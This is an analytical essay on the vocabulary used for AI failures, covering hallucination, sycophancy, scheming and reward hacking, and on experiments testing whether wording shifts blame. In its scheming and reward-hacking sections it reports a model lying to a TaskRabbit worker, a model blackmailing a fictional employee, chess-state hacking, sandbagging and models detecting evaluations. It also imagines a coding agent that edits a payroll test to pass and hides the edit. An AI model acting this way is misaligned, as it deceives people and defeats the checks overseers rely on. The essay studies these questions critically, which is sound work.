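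Hicks and colleagues argue in Scientific American for dropping "hallucination" partly because it encourages people to see chatbots as human. According to Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan pointed out in 2025 that "bullshit" has the same problem, since bullshitters are human too. They did not conclude that everyone should give up metaphors, and they think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better ones than Frankfurt's. Osler is inclined to agree with them that a metaphor should be judged by how well it helps people understand the dangers, and she suspects that different metaphors bring out different features.

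Osler uses "hallucinate" for cases in which people hallucinate *with* AI. In one such case, in December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. The false belief began with Chail, and the chatbot affirmed it and helped to sustain it. Saying that "the chatbot hallucinated" or "the chatbot bullshitted" would leave out Chail's part.

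Hicks and colleagues also worry that treating the programs as agents may shift blame away from users and programmers. The word "bullshit" does not prevent this, since a bullshitter is as much an agent as a hallucinator. It arguably makes the problem worse, because people blame bullshitters but do not normally blame anyone for hallucinating. The word directs attention to the developer only if the speaker says whose bullshit it is. Bergstrom and Ogbunu did so in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023). They argued that bullshitting requires intent, but the intent need not be the AI's. In their view, algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people without concern for truth or consistency.

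Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object to Hicks and colleagues' version of this argument. They say that there is no evidence that OpenAI's developers set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT is for, and that the argument shifts attention from the chatbot's mistakes to its makers' intentions. The first objection is fair, although carelessness about truth, which Bergstrom and Ogbunu allege, would be easier to establish than deceit. The second matters for explaining how the mistakes arise, but considering the makers' intentions helps in deciding who is responsible for them.

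Treating a falsehood as a lapse does not clearly favour the company. A product that usually works but has gone wrong is defective, and people generally expect manufacturers to answer for defects. But if a chatbot that invents facts is working as designed, the company can reply that it never promised anything else and that customers should have checked. Pantsar and Fabry come close to this position when they argue that a system designed to be right most of the time is bound to make some mistakes, that "issue" may be a more accurate word for these than "error", and that users are partly responsible for dealing with them. An engineer who describes every missed tumour as part of the expected 6% is making a similar argument.

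### Confabulation and the case for plain words

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", another term from psychiatry, to "hallucination". People who confabulate, for instance because of dementia or a brain injury, produce false details without recognising that they are false. Smith and colleagues think this describes a language model better, because the model is "making things up" rather than seeing something that isn't there. They also favour the word because, they say, it does not imply consciousness. That claim is doubtful, since they define confabulation as producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and the patients who do this are conscious people with memories.

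Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, so Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and a human who checks its output to the missing right hemisphere. They have medicine in mind, where that human would usually be a clinician. The analogy makes the clinician part of the mechanism, so if a dose the model invented reaches a patient, the clinician looks like the part that failed. Elish describes something similar happening to pilots and safety drivers. Smith and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They want clearer language partly so that people can "build trust and drive adoption".

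Pantsar and Fabry think none of these words works, even as a metaphor. On the theory they use, a metaphor helps people understand something less familiar by mapping something familiar onto it. They identify three ways this can fail: the two things may be too different, there may be no workable way to match their features, or the supposedly familiar thing may itself be unclear.

In their view, "hallucination" fails on all three counts. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. They occur in perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, which cognitive scientists generally treat as a kind of action. And researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. "Confabulation" is just as unclear. Narrowing the term to false memories of one's own life doesn't help, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshit" fails because a chatbot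 has no agenda.

These tests look too strict. Pantsar and Fabry's own example of a useful metaphor is the mind as a machine, which lets people say "I'm a little rusty today". Minds don't rust, but the phrase still conveys that someone is out of practice. If the differences between a person and a chatbot rule out "hallucination", the differences between a mind and metal should rule out "rusty" too. Pantsar and Fabry consider the objection that people use these words in an everyday sense, not a scientific one, and reply that ordinary people probably don't share an everyday sense either. That may be so, but people also disagree about what counts as "rusty" and still understand one another.

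Pantsar and Fabry's practical argument is harder to dismiss. Most people realise that a thermostat has no desires, but it is less obvious that a chatbot has none, so some listeners will take the metaphor literally. They may then rely on a chatbot for emotional advice as if it understood them. Pantsar and Fabry also suspect that companies find "hallucination" convenient because it disguises a weakness in a product they are trying to sell, which is close to Klein's charge. Their main support for this suspicion is OpenAI's footnote about the word.

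They would rather say "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong", and they challenge others to explain what a metaphor adds. One answer is that "wrong" is too broad. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) restricts "confabulation" to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they vary with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses when it picks words. When researchers ask a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it may name the right variant one time and a wrong one another time, even with identical instructions. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai seem to be confabulations in this sense. A common misconception that a model has learned from its training text is not a confabulation, because the model repeats it every time.

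This distinction helps people both fix errors and assign blame. A user can often catch an arbitrary answer by asking the same question several times, whereas a learned misconception will persist however often the question is repeated, which suggests that somebody should check the training data. But nothing in the definition depends on psychiatry, and the term "arbitrary error" would work just as well.

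Critics of "hallucination" disagree about whether "confabulation" is also a problem. In his United Nations University article against "hallucination", Tshilidzi Marwala recommends replacing it with "model confabulation", "data-driven fabrication" or "factual inconsistency". He says these terms focus attention on the data and the model's design. The same article ends by rejecting "psychiatric poetry". "Confabulation" may be becoming less popular among philosophers, even though a US standards agency has adopted it. In the abstract of the 2026 *Synthese* version of their paper, Pantsar and Fabry list only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as the most popular metaphors.

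### Sycophancy and complacency

A sycophant flatters somebody important to gain an advantage. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a language model cannot do this, because it has no interests and nothing to gain. They trace the word to ancient Athens, where a *sykophantes* was a malicious accuser. Its meaning has changed several times, but it has always involved a person acting for a purpose. They prefer "complacent," because the model goes along with what the user says and does not look for problems.

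Germani and Spitale think that calling models complacent rather than sycophantic would help people find the cause of the behaviour. If researchers come to see a model as having a servile character, they may try to teach it not to flatter without changing the rewards that encouraged flattery. Developers, however, can actually be sycophantic. A company might deliberately keep its chatbot agreeable to retain users, while a well-meaning company might get the same result accidentally by training its chatbot on users' short-term satisfaction. Germani and Spitale call the model merely complacent in both cases. This distinction between developer and model is useful because the two companies deserve different amounts of blame, and "the model is sycophantic" describes both cases.

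It is less clear that the distinction needs the word "complacent". The word is a reproach when applied to a person, such as a night watchman who has stopped doing his rounds, and Germani and Spitale themselves describe its modern sense as a kind of epistemic or moral laxity. Calling a model complacent therefore still attributes a human failing to it, but without the motive that "sycophantic" implies. This makes the charge against the model less serious, since carelessness is usually a lesser fault than self-seeking. Neither "a complacent model" nor "a sycophantic model" mentions the developer.

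"Complacency" also fits some of the behaviour badly. It is a failure to object, so the word describes a chatbot that accepts a false premise, but not one that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant without being asked. Unprompted praise was a large part of what people disliked about the GPT-4o update.

Germani and Spitale say that complacency has the further advantage of being measurable, for example by counting how often a model accepts false premises or how much its answers change with the user's framing. They think nobody can measure sycophancy in a machine because it presupposes motives. But in 2022 Perez and colleagues measured the effect of users' apparent views on models' answers, under the name "sycophancy", without having to settle any question about motives. Computer scientists have long called an algorithm "greedy" if it takes the best immediate option at every step, without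 implying that it has desires. "Sycophancy" could become a technical term in the same way, although the risk of confusion is greater because a model's compliments resemble those of a human sycophant.

Germani and Spitale name AI literacy as the remedy in their subtitle. They want people to learn about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and to write prompts that invite disagreement. A user who asks "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" is asking for confirmation and will tend to get it. Teaching people to ask differently may well help, but it gives users a task, even though Germani and Spitale's argument was meant to locate agency in developers and institutions.

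Germani and Spitale say that developers could reward correction and penalise uncritical agreement, but they think commercial pressure discourages this because disagreement makes a chatbot less pleasant to use. If they are right about the pressure, companies will probably prefer educating users to retraining models. Teaching users to prompt carefully then makes it easier to blame those who don't.

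### Scheming and the talking apes

The dispute over "scheming" is partly about evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

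The first of the paper's four criticisms of scheming research is that it relies on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve an online test designed to keep bots out. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse the web.

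Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a clear hypothesis or a proper comparison. In Palisade's chess experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of hacking, but the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks, and those may just have been bad moves. In a study of "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to certain questions and the models did, which could simply show that models follow instructions.

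Their third complaint is that nobody has a theory of what would count as scheming. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. The result sounds alarming when the goals are "finish these maths problems" and "shut yourself down". But a model might waver in the same way if a researcher told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, and nobody would worry about that. In one widely reported experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

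Finally, the critics object to the language. One experiment showed that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and its authors described this as models knowing when someone is evaluating them. The critics compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones. They also point out that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

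If these criticisms are right, much of the behaviour in some experiments results from how the researcher wrote the scenario. Saying "the model schemed" then obscures the researcher's role, much as "the chatbot hallucinated" is said to obscure the company's.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments replied that the right standard depends on an experiment's purpose. Measuring how often a model would misbehave in practice requires careful comparisons, because it is easy to make a model do something by telling it to. But if a developer believes that its model always follows certain rules, a stress test can disprove this with a single clear violation, however artificial the scenario. The blackmail experiment was a stress test, and the researchers who ran it had said prominently that it did not represent normal use. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it does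 not justify citing the experiment as evidence of what models ordinarily do.

The same researcher was much less sympathetic to the complaint about language, arguing that without words such as "believe" and "want", the papers would be far harder for the public to follow and the science would be no better. The actor comparison also supports using these words. If a model plays characters who have beliefs and aims, those terms accurately describe the characters, and the helpful assistant is the character that users nearly always meet. Another defender added that deception cannot be defined without mental terms, since it means trying to make somebody believe what the deceiver thinks is false.

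This seems right, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the character. A playwright writes the gangster's lines. Similarly, a chatbot's developer trains the assistant character, the deployer gives it further instructions, and in an experiment the researcher writes the scenario. One can accept that the character "wants" to avoid replacement and still hold these people responsible for what it does.

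People argued for talking about what machines want long before chatbots existed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win than to trace the electricity through its circuits. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1983 that people have no choice but to say a machine "is trying" to do something if it may act in a way that nobody anticipated but that a goal would later explain.

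In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, Jessica accepts that talking as if a program had a mind can be useful, but thinks McCarthy's argument mainly supports doing so for a basic kind of debugging. She argues that people easily slip from reasoning "as if" a program had a mind to believing that it has one, and that a suicidal person may be worse off for assuming that a chatbot understands their situation. She also discusses the philosopher Keith Frankish, who would credit a chatbot with a single desire, to play the game of conversation. On this view, a company is mistaken if it gives a retired model a blog because the model asked for one, since asking for things is part of the game.

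Prediction is a reasonable test for "scheming" too. Saying that an agent "is trying to make the tests pass" implies that it may delete a test it cannot pass. Saying that it "is scheming" implies more, for instance that it will behave better when it believes somebody is watching. If its behaviour doesn't change when it believes this, calling it scheming adds alarm without helping to predict what it will do.

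Some people who write about AI risk complain that "schemer" has no settled meaning. Without one, the label can't be used to predict anything. They ask whether one lie is enough to make an AI a schemer, or whether it has to hide its aims consistently. Plenty of employees profess more enthusiasm for their company's values than they feel. If a visitor from 2030 announced that most AI agents were schemers, but meant only that they told fibs like this, the announcement would frighten people for no good reason.

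Carlsmith did define a schemer, as an AI that does well in training as a means to power, so the complaint is too strong. But his definition leaves open how strong or constant the motive must be, and many people now use the word without his definition in mind. Some defend a sharp line on practical grounds. If an AI lies 99% of the time, its overseers can question many copies until one tells the truth, but this fails if it always lies. However, an honest AI may occasionally confess to a plot that does not exist, so a rare confession is weak evidence.

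### Two meanings of reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" for two different things, even though it has a mathematical definition. One is the exploitation of a misspecified reward, which is the sense Skalse and colleagues define. During training, a model finds a way to score highly that its developers would rather not have rewarded, as the boat did by circling for power-ups. To diagnose this kind of exploitation, an observer has to know what the developers rewarded as well as how the model behaved.

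The other is gaming a task. Someone describes a job to a finished model, and the model takes a shortcut that passes the check without doing what the person wanted. This need not involve a reward. In the tests described in METR's 2025 report on reward hacking, the models received no reward for their scores. METR took their behaviour as evidence that they had learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn a reward.

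Exploiting a misspecified reward in training often does lead a model to game tasks, but each can happen without the other. A reward that slightly favours the word "genuinely" will produce a model that says it too often, which exploits the reward but isn't cheating at anything. Sycophancy that a model learns from raters' preferences is a more serious example. A model can also learn to game tasks from documents about reward hacking in its training text, without having exploited a reward. Some people also speculate that sound training can make a model so persistent that it resorts to shortcuts when a task is too hard.

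The label "exploiting a misspecified reward" implies that the fault lies with whoever wrote the reward. "Gaming a task" implies that it lies in the model's learned habits, which sounds like blaming the model, although the developer chose the training that produced them. A faulty reward is a specific mistake that someone can find and correct, so the developer could have foreseen it more easily than a bad habit that grew out of a sound reward. The remedy for such a habit may be to train the model to admit when it can't complete a task.

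When one name covers gaming both during training and by finished models, readers who see a model game a task can easily conclude that its developer wrote a bad reward. Palisade's paper on chess could give that impression because it explained specification gaming with examples from training. Its own experiment, however, gave finished models written instructions and a chess game to play, and the paper did not examine how those models had been trained.

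### One edited test, five descriptions

Suppose a payroll company asks a coding agent to rewrite the function that calculates overtime and make sure all the tests pass. According to one test, someone who works 45 hours at £20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, should receive £950. The agent's new code ignores the higher rate and gives £900. Instead of correcting the code, the agent changes 950 to 900 in the test file and reports that all tests pass. A busy employee approves the change, and the company starts underpaying its staff.

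| Description | Who appears to be at fault | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Whoever built the agent, or set it up with permission to edit tests | Repair the software or change the permissions |
| Specification gaming | The employee who asked for passing tests when the company needed correct pay | Write better instructions and keep some tests where the agent cannot see them |
| Reward hacking, in the training sense | The developer, who rewarded passing tests without checking how the model passed them | Correct the reward and retrain the model |
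| Cheating | The agent, which broke a rule that it could have recognised | Monitor the agent and train it to admit failure |
| Scheming | The agent, as a hidden opponent | Stop using it, inspect its earlier work and limit what it can reach |

Several of these descriptions could be true at once. The developer may have rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means, the employee may have given a careless instruction, and the agent may have been able to tell that nobody wanted the edit. Each description concerns a different point in the same chain of events and needs different evidence.

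"Bug" requires the least evidence, if it only means that the software did not do what its makers intended. "Specification gaming" is literally true, since the tests did pass, but it is a little unfair to the employee. DeepMind's robot arm had only the height of a red block to go on, whereas an agent that can read English could probably have worked out that the company did not want it to edit the answers. Calling the edit "reward hacking" in the training sense requires knowledge of the agent's training, which the payroll company is unlikely to have. To test whether "cheating" fits, the company could ask the agent, as METR asked o3, whether the edit matched what the user wanted. If it says no, a simple misunderstanding becomes less likely.

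The label "scheming" needs the most evidence. The agent's report was true but left out the edit, so it might count as a covert action by the standard Apollo and OpenAI used in 2025. It would fall well short of Carlsmith's standard, because nothing suggests that the agent was seeking power. If the agent had written "I changed the expected figure because it looked wrong", the same edit with the same consequences might have been an honest mistake.

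None of the five descriptions mentions the employee who approved the change. The company also does not have to choose between them before it acts. It could make the test file read-only, which would have prevented this edit whichever description is used. However, the agent could then have written code that returns £950 for that one example and the wrong amount for everybody else.

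## Experiments on wording and blame

Several teams have tested whether wording affects blame when an AI system is involved, and their results are mostly weak, mixed or null. They varied the grammar of a story or how human a description sounded, which are the two features of language behind the critics' argument. None of them swapped one label for another, such as "hallucination" for "error" or "fabrication".

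### Accidents with a human culprit

The idea that wording affects blame has good support when the possible culprit is a person. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith, who starts a small fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions described the same events with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

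Students who read the agentive version gave Mrs Smith an average blame rating of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others gave her 4.01. Both groups also decided how much she should pay towards $1,500 of damage. The average was $935 in the first group and $689 in the second, so the change in grammar raised the amount by nearly $250.

To test whether wording affects the bill only by affecting blame, Fausey and Boroditsky told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The students charged her more when the panel blamed her more, but the agentive story still raised the average bill from $578 to $731.

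They then tried an event that most people already knew about. During the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some of the 589 online participants read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice", and others that "part of the bodice tore". Many also watched the video. People who read that Timberlake tore the bodice gave him 39% of the blame, compared with 30% in the other group, and the effect was much the same whether or not they had seen the video. The first group also wanted to fine him about $89,000, compared with $58,000 in the second.

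In the non-agentive version, the blame taken off Timberlake went mainly to chance, whose share rose from 34% to 43%. The wording did not change how much people blamed Jackson or how much they thought the broadcaster, CBS, should pay. Critics of AI labels usually say that the labels shift blame from the company to the machine. The Timberlake result suggests that a sentence such as "an error occurred" could instead make a failure look like bad luck, so that people blame neither the company nor the machine.

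Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77% of cases whose records contained "burned it" and in 57% of those with "it burned". But the researchers point out that witnesses may have said "burned it" more often when the defendant had done it. People do tend to choose agentive verbs for outcomes they think were intentional. Measuring the influence of AI labels from news stories or court records raises the same problem, which experiments avoid by assigning the wording at random.

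The candle result has held up in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both candle experiments with a large sample of native English speakers in the United States and found the same effects (*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*). They committed to a plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Among Croatian students who read the story in Croatian, agentive wording raised blame less and did not affect the penalty. Posavec followed up with descriptions of several accidents and found that wording affected blame in only some of them and the penalty in none (*The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*). So grammar can shift blame enough to matter, but the effect depends on the language and the accident.

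Applying this to AI takes some care. The two stories differ in whether Mrs Smith, the person who might be at fault, is described as the doer. For the pharmacy whose chatbot invents a dose, the closest equivalent would be comparing "the pharmacy published a wrong dose" with "a wrong dose appeared on the pharmacy's website". Experiments on AI have mostly varied whether the machine is described as the doer instead.

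### Dr. A.I.

Petersen and Almor (2025) ran the experiment closest to the critics' claim, reported in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished the survey and could recall the story. In the story, a language model called Dr. A.I., made by the company Health A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for a common cold. Several people end up in hospital, and one dies. In both versions of the story, the families are preparing a large lawsuit against the company.

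In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company designed Dr. A.I. to give accurate advice based on the company's data, and the software generated the recommendation. Participants then rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100. Petersen and Almor predicted that agent wording would raise the AI's responsibility rating and lower the company's.

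| Party | Agent wording (57 people) | Instrument wording (65 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

The averages barely differ between the two wordings. The largest gap is for the company, which people held slightly more responsible when the wording made the AI the doer, contrary to the prediction. With so few participants, this gap could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of agent wording on the company's rating runs from about 5 points lower to about 11 points higher, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

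Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor summary of these data, because many people chose 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that relies on the order of the ratings and not on the distances between them. It also allowed the effect of wording to depend on how much experience with AI each student reported, which statisticians call an interaction. In simplified form,

$$\text{effect of wording} = b_1 + b_2 \times \log(\text{AI experience}).$$

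If $b_1$ and $b_2$ have opposite signs, the effect shrinks as experience rises and may eventually reverse.

Petersen and Almor found an interaction between wording and experience with AI in how responsible students held the AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students tended to hold it less responsible. The two tendencies cancel out in the averages. This fits the theory that people who lack their own picture of how a system works adopt the one the wording suggests. However, chance can also produce this sort of pattern in a sample of 122, so the result needs replication.

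The result for the company matters more to the dispute about labels, but it is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor report that all participants held the company less responsible in the agent version (z = −2.01, p = 0.036) and that the effect was stronger among students with more AI experience (z = 2.42, p = 0.015). But the two coefficients have opposite signs, so the effect should weaken or reverse as experience rises. If the company model used the same coding as the AI model, the signs mean that students with little experience held the company more responsible in the agent version, and only more experienced students held it less responsible. That reading would fit the averages much better. A smaller discrepancy is that a z of −2.01 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, not 0.036.

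Students in this group also didn't need much experience to count as "more experienced". On average, they rated their own experience at 20 out of 100, and the most common rating was 0. Petersen and Almor acknowledge that software engineers, for example, might respond quite differently.

Besides the difference in grammar, only the agent version states that Dr. A.I. "made an error" and uses the mental words "tried" and "knew". Any of these could have raised the AI's rating among inexperienced students. "Error" is one of the plain words that people propose as a substitute for "hallucination", but saying that the AI made an error still presents the AI as the culprit.

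Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive language can keep even experienced people from holding AI companies accountable. Their data don't support such a strong warning. Under both wordings, participants gave the company about 20 points more responsibility than the AI.

### Humanlike passages and harmful scenarios

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger test with 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Of the participants, 337 read about language models and 381 read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products.

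Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into two versions. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The editing changed mental verbs and agentive grammar together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The articles explained in a neutral tone how the technology works and were not about accidents. The humanlike passages on language models never use the word "hallucination", although the paper's introduction gives it as an example of what critics object to.

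Participants judged responsibility in six short scenarios before the reading and six different ones afterwards. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours and the customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), with no ties. Before the reading, they generally ranked the user first, the developer second and the AI last, though the average ranks were close, at roughly 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2.

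The effect of humanlike language is the change in ranking among people who read the humanlike version, minus the change among people who read the plain version. For language models, the developer's average rank moved towards less responsibility in both groups, by 0.03 in the humanlike group and 0.04 in the plain group. The difference of about 0.01 is very small on a scale two points wide.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but that doesn't show that there is none, because the sample may have been too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

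$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}.$$

A value of 5 means the data were five times as likely if humanlike wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at about 83%. Following a common convention, Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect, above 10 as strong evidence, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive. Values below one-third would favour an effect.

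| Who was responsible | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 1.55 (inconclusive) | 6.67 |
| Developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI system | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 4.33 | 7.32 |

For language models, there is moderate evidence that humanlike wording did not change how much responsibility people assigned to the developer. The results for the user and the AI also lean towards no effect, but fall just short of the threshold for moderate evidence. The other inconclusive outcomes were fear of losing control of AI, expectations about whether AI will match doctors and teachers, and whether it can replace human contact. Only the result for teachers leaned towards an effect, and it did so weakly. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, and the exception was again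 expectations about teachers.

Calculating how likely the data would be if wording had some effect requires an assumption about which effect sizes are plausible. For responsibility, Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around a quarter of a rank. If they had expected effects half that size, the figure of 4.91 for developers would have dropped to 2.60, which is inconclusive. The figure drops because smaller effects take more data to distinguish from no effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate shift in blame, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

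To check that a single session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI, including an account of the experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. The readers became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing. But their rankings of who was responsible for harm hardly changed. The evidence favoured no change for users and developers and was inconclusive for the AI.

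This weakens the null result on blame. The check shows that reading can change people's general opinion of AI within an hour, but not that the ranking task would detect a change in blame. Someone who came to see the AI as somewhat more responsible, but still less responsible than the developer, would give the same ranking.

The articles also did little to change how people wrote. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. Those who read the humanlike articles on language models did not increase their use of humanlike language any more than those who read the plain version (Bayes factor of about 18 in favor of no difference). People don't seem to pick up this language just by reading it, at least over one session.

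### Blaming the assistant and blaming the company

*The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility* (Mello et al., 2026) reports the result that best fits the critics' fears. In the study, 430 people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant doing good and bad things. The assistant was very humanlike, slightly humanlike or not humanlike at all. Participants blamed the AI more when it was more humanlike. Those who held the AI more responsible held the company that created it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68. Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence that responsibility moves from the company to the machine.

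A correlation of −0.68 is strong, since the scale runs from −1 to 1. But it describes differences between people, and the critics' claim is about the effect of changing the wording. Suppose half the readers in every group think that a machine can be responsible for harm, and give the AI 80 points and the company 40. The other half think that only people and companies can be responsible, and give the AI 10 and the company 90. The correlation between the two ratings will be −1, even if the wording has no effect on anyone.

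Combining the correlation with the finding that humanlike assistants attract more blame does not make it more informative. Suppose the humanlike version adds 10 points to every reader's rating of the AI and does not change any rating of the company. Half the readers of that version then give the AI 90 instead of 80 and the company 40, and the other half give the AI 20 instead of 10 and the company 90. Across readers of both versions, the correlation is still about −0.99. An experiment can therefore produce both of Mello and colleagues' findings even if humanlike language never reduces the blame a company receives.

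The Dr. A.I. data had a similar pattern. Students with less experience of AI held the AI more responsible but held the company no less responsible. The correlation between experience and the responsibility rating was −0.29 for the AI and −0.03 for the company. Participants could give both as much responsibility as they liked. If an experiment instead asks people to divide a fixed total between the parties, some negative correlation between the parties' shares is inevitable.

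To show that humanlike descriptions excuse the company, researchers need to compare the company's average rating between the versions. People received their version at random, so a lower average in the humanlike version would be direct evidence that the description lowered the rating.

*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, also tested the effect of wording. Participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform who gave incorrect medical advice that cost a user money. The adviser was a person, an AI described in humanlike terms, or an AI described in mechanical terms. Describing the AI as humanlike rather than mechanical had no significant effect on how participants assigned responsibility. Participants blamed the human adviser less than the AI advisers, so whether the adviser was an AI seems to have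 mattered more than how the AI was described.

In the same thesis, participants who credited the AI adviser with deeper human qualities tended to blame the platform less, even though the assigned wording made no significant difference. As in the home assistant study, this is an association between people's own views. People who readily see a mind in a machine may also be more forgiving of companies, for reasons unrelated to the wording.

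### Trust, credit and human teammates

Wording could also affect blame indirectly, by making people trust a system too much. If a customer relies on a chatbot because it was described in human terms, they are more likely to act on a bad answer, and other people may then blame the customer.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether describing AI products in humanlike terms increases trust. They invented 16 products and grouped them into eight pairs of similar ones, such as two legal advisers or two drones. The 954 participants saw one product in each pair described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms, with the descriptions assigned at random. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one described in humanlike terms 2,544 times (51%) and the one described in plain terms 2,441 times (49%),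 which is consistent with no preference.

Preferences varied by product. People preferred humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. For the two legal advisers, they preferred the plain description of Judy but the humanlike description of JurisDecide. Inie and colleagues had also sorted humanlike language into types, such as words that present a system as thinking and words that present it as acting. In their first study, words about thinking seemed to increase trust. In the second, they reassigned the types to different products, and preferences followed the product rather than the type of language. Many participants explained their choice by what was at stake if the system failed, including one who trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

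Mello and colleagues did find an effect on trust in a separate study of 309 people who talked to a chatbot. More humanlike language increased trust on every measure. But their study varied how the chatbot itself talked, whereas Inie and colleagues varied how other people described a product. Names for AI failures are also descriptions by other people. A chatbot that says "I feel terrible about that mistake" may well affect its user more than a journalist who writes that the chatbot hallucinated.

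Wording may also affect how people divide credit. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for more than $430,000. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that describing such a system as an agent instead of a tool made people see it as more humanlike and changed how they divided credit among the humans involved. But the family of a patient who took a fatal dose is in a very different position from a collector admiring a picture, and may respond to wording differently.

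Working with an AI can even increase the blame a human receives. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine processing bank loans with a partner and then learning that the team's decisions had been discriminatory, but not who had caused the problem. People whose partner was an AI rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those whose partner was human. In three further studies, participants assigned 9 to 14 more points of responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to the equivalent member of an all-human team, whether they were judging themselves or somebody else.

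Nyilasy and colleagues attributed the effect to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as working within limits set by others, so they expected the human to exercise judgment. Whether people thought the AI had a mind did not explain the result. The studies were not preregistered, but the effect appeared in all four.

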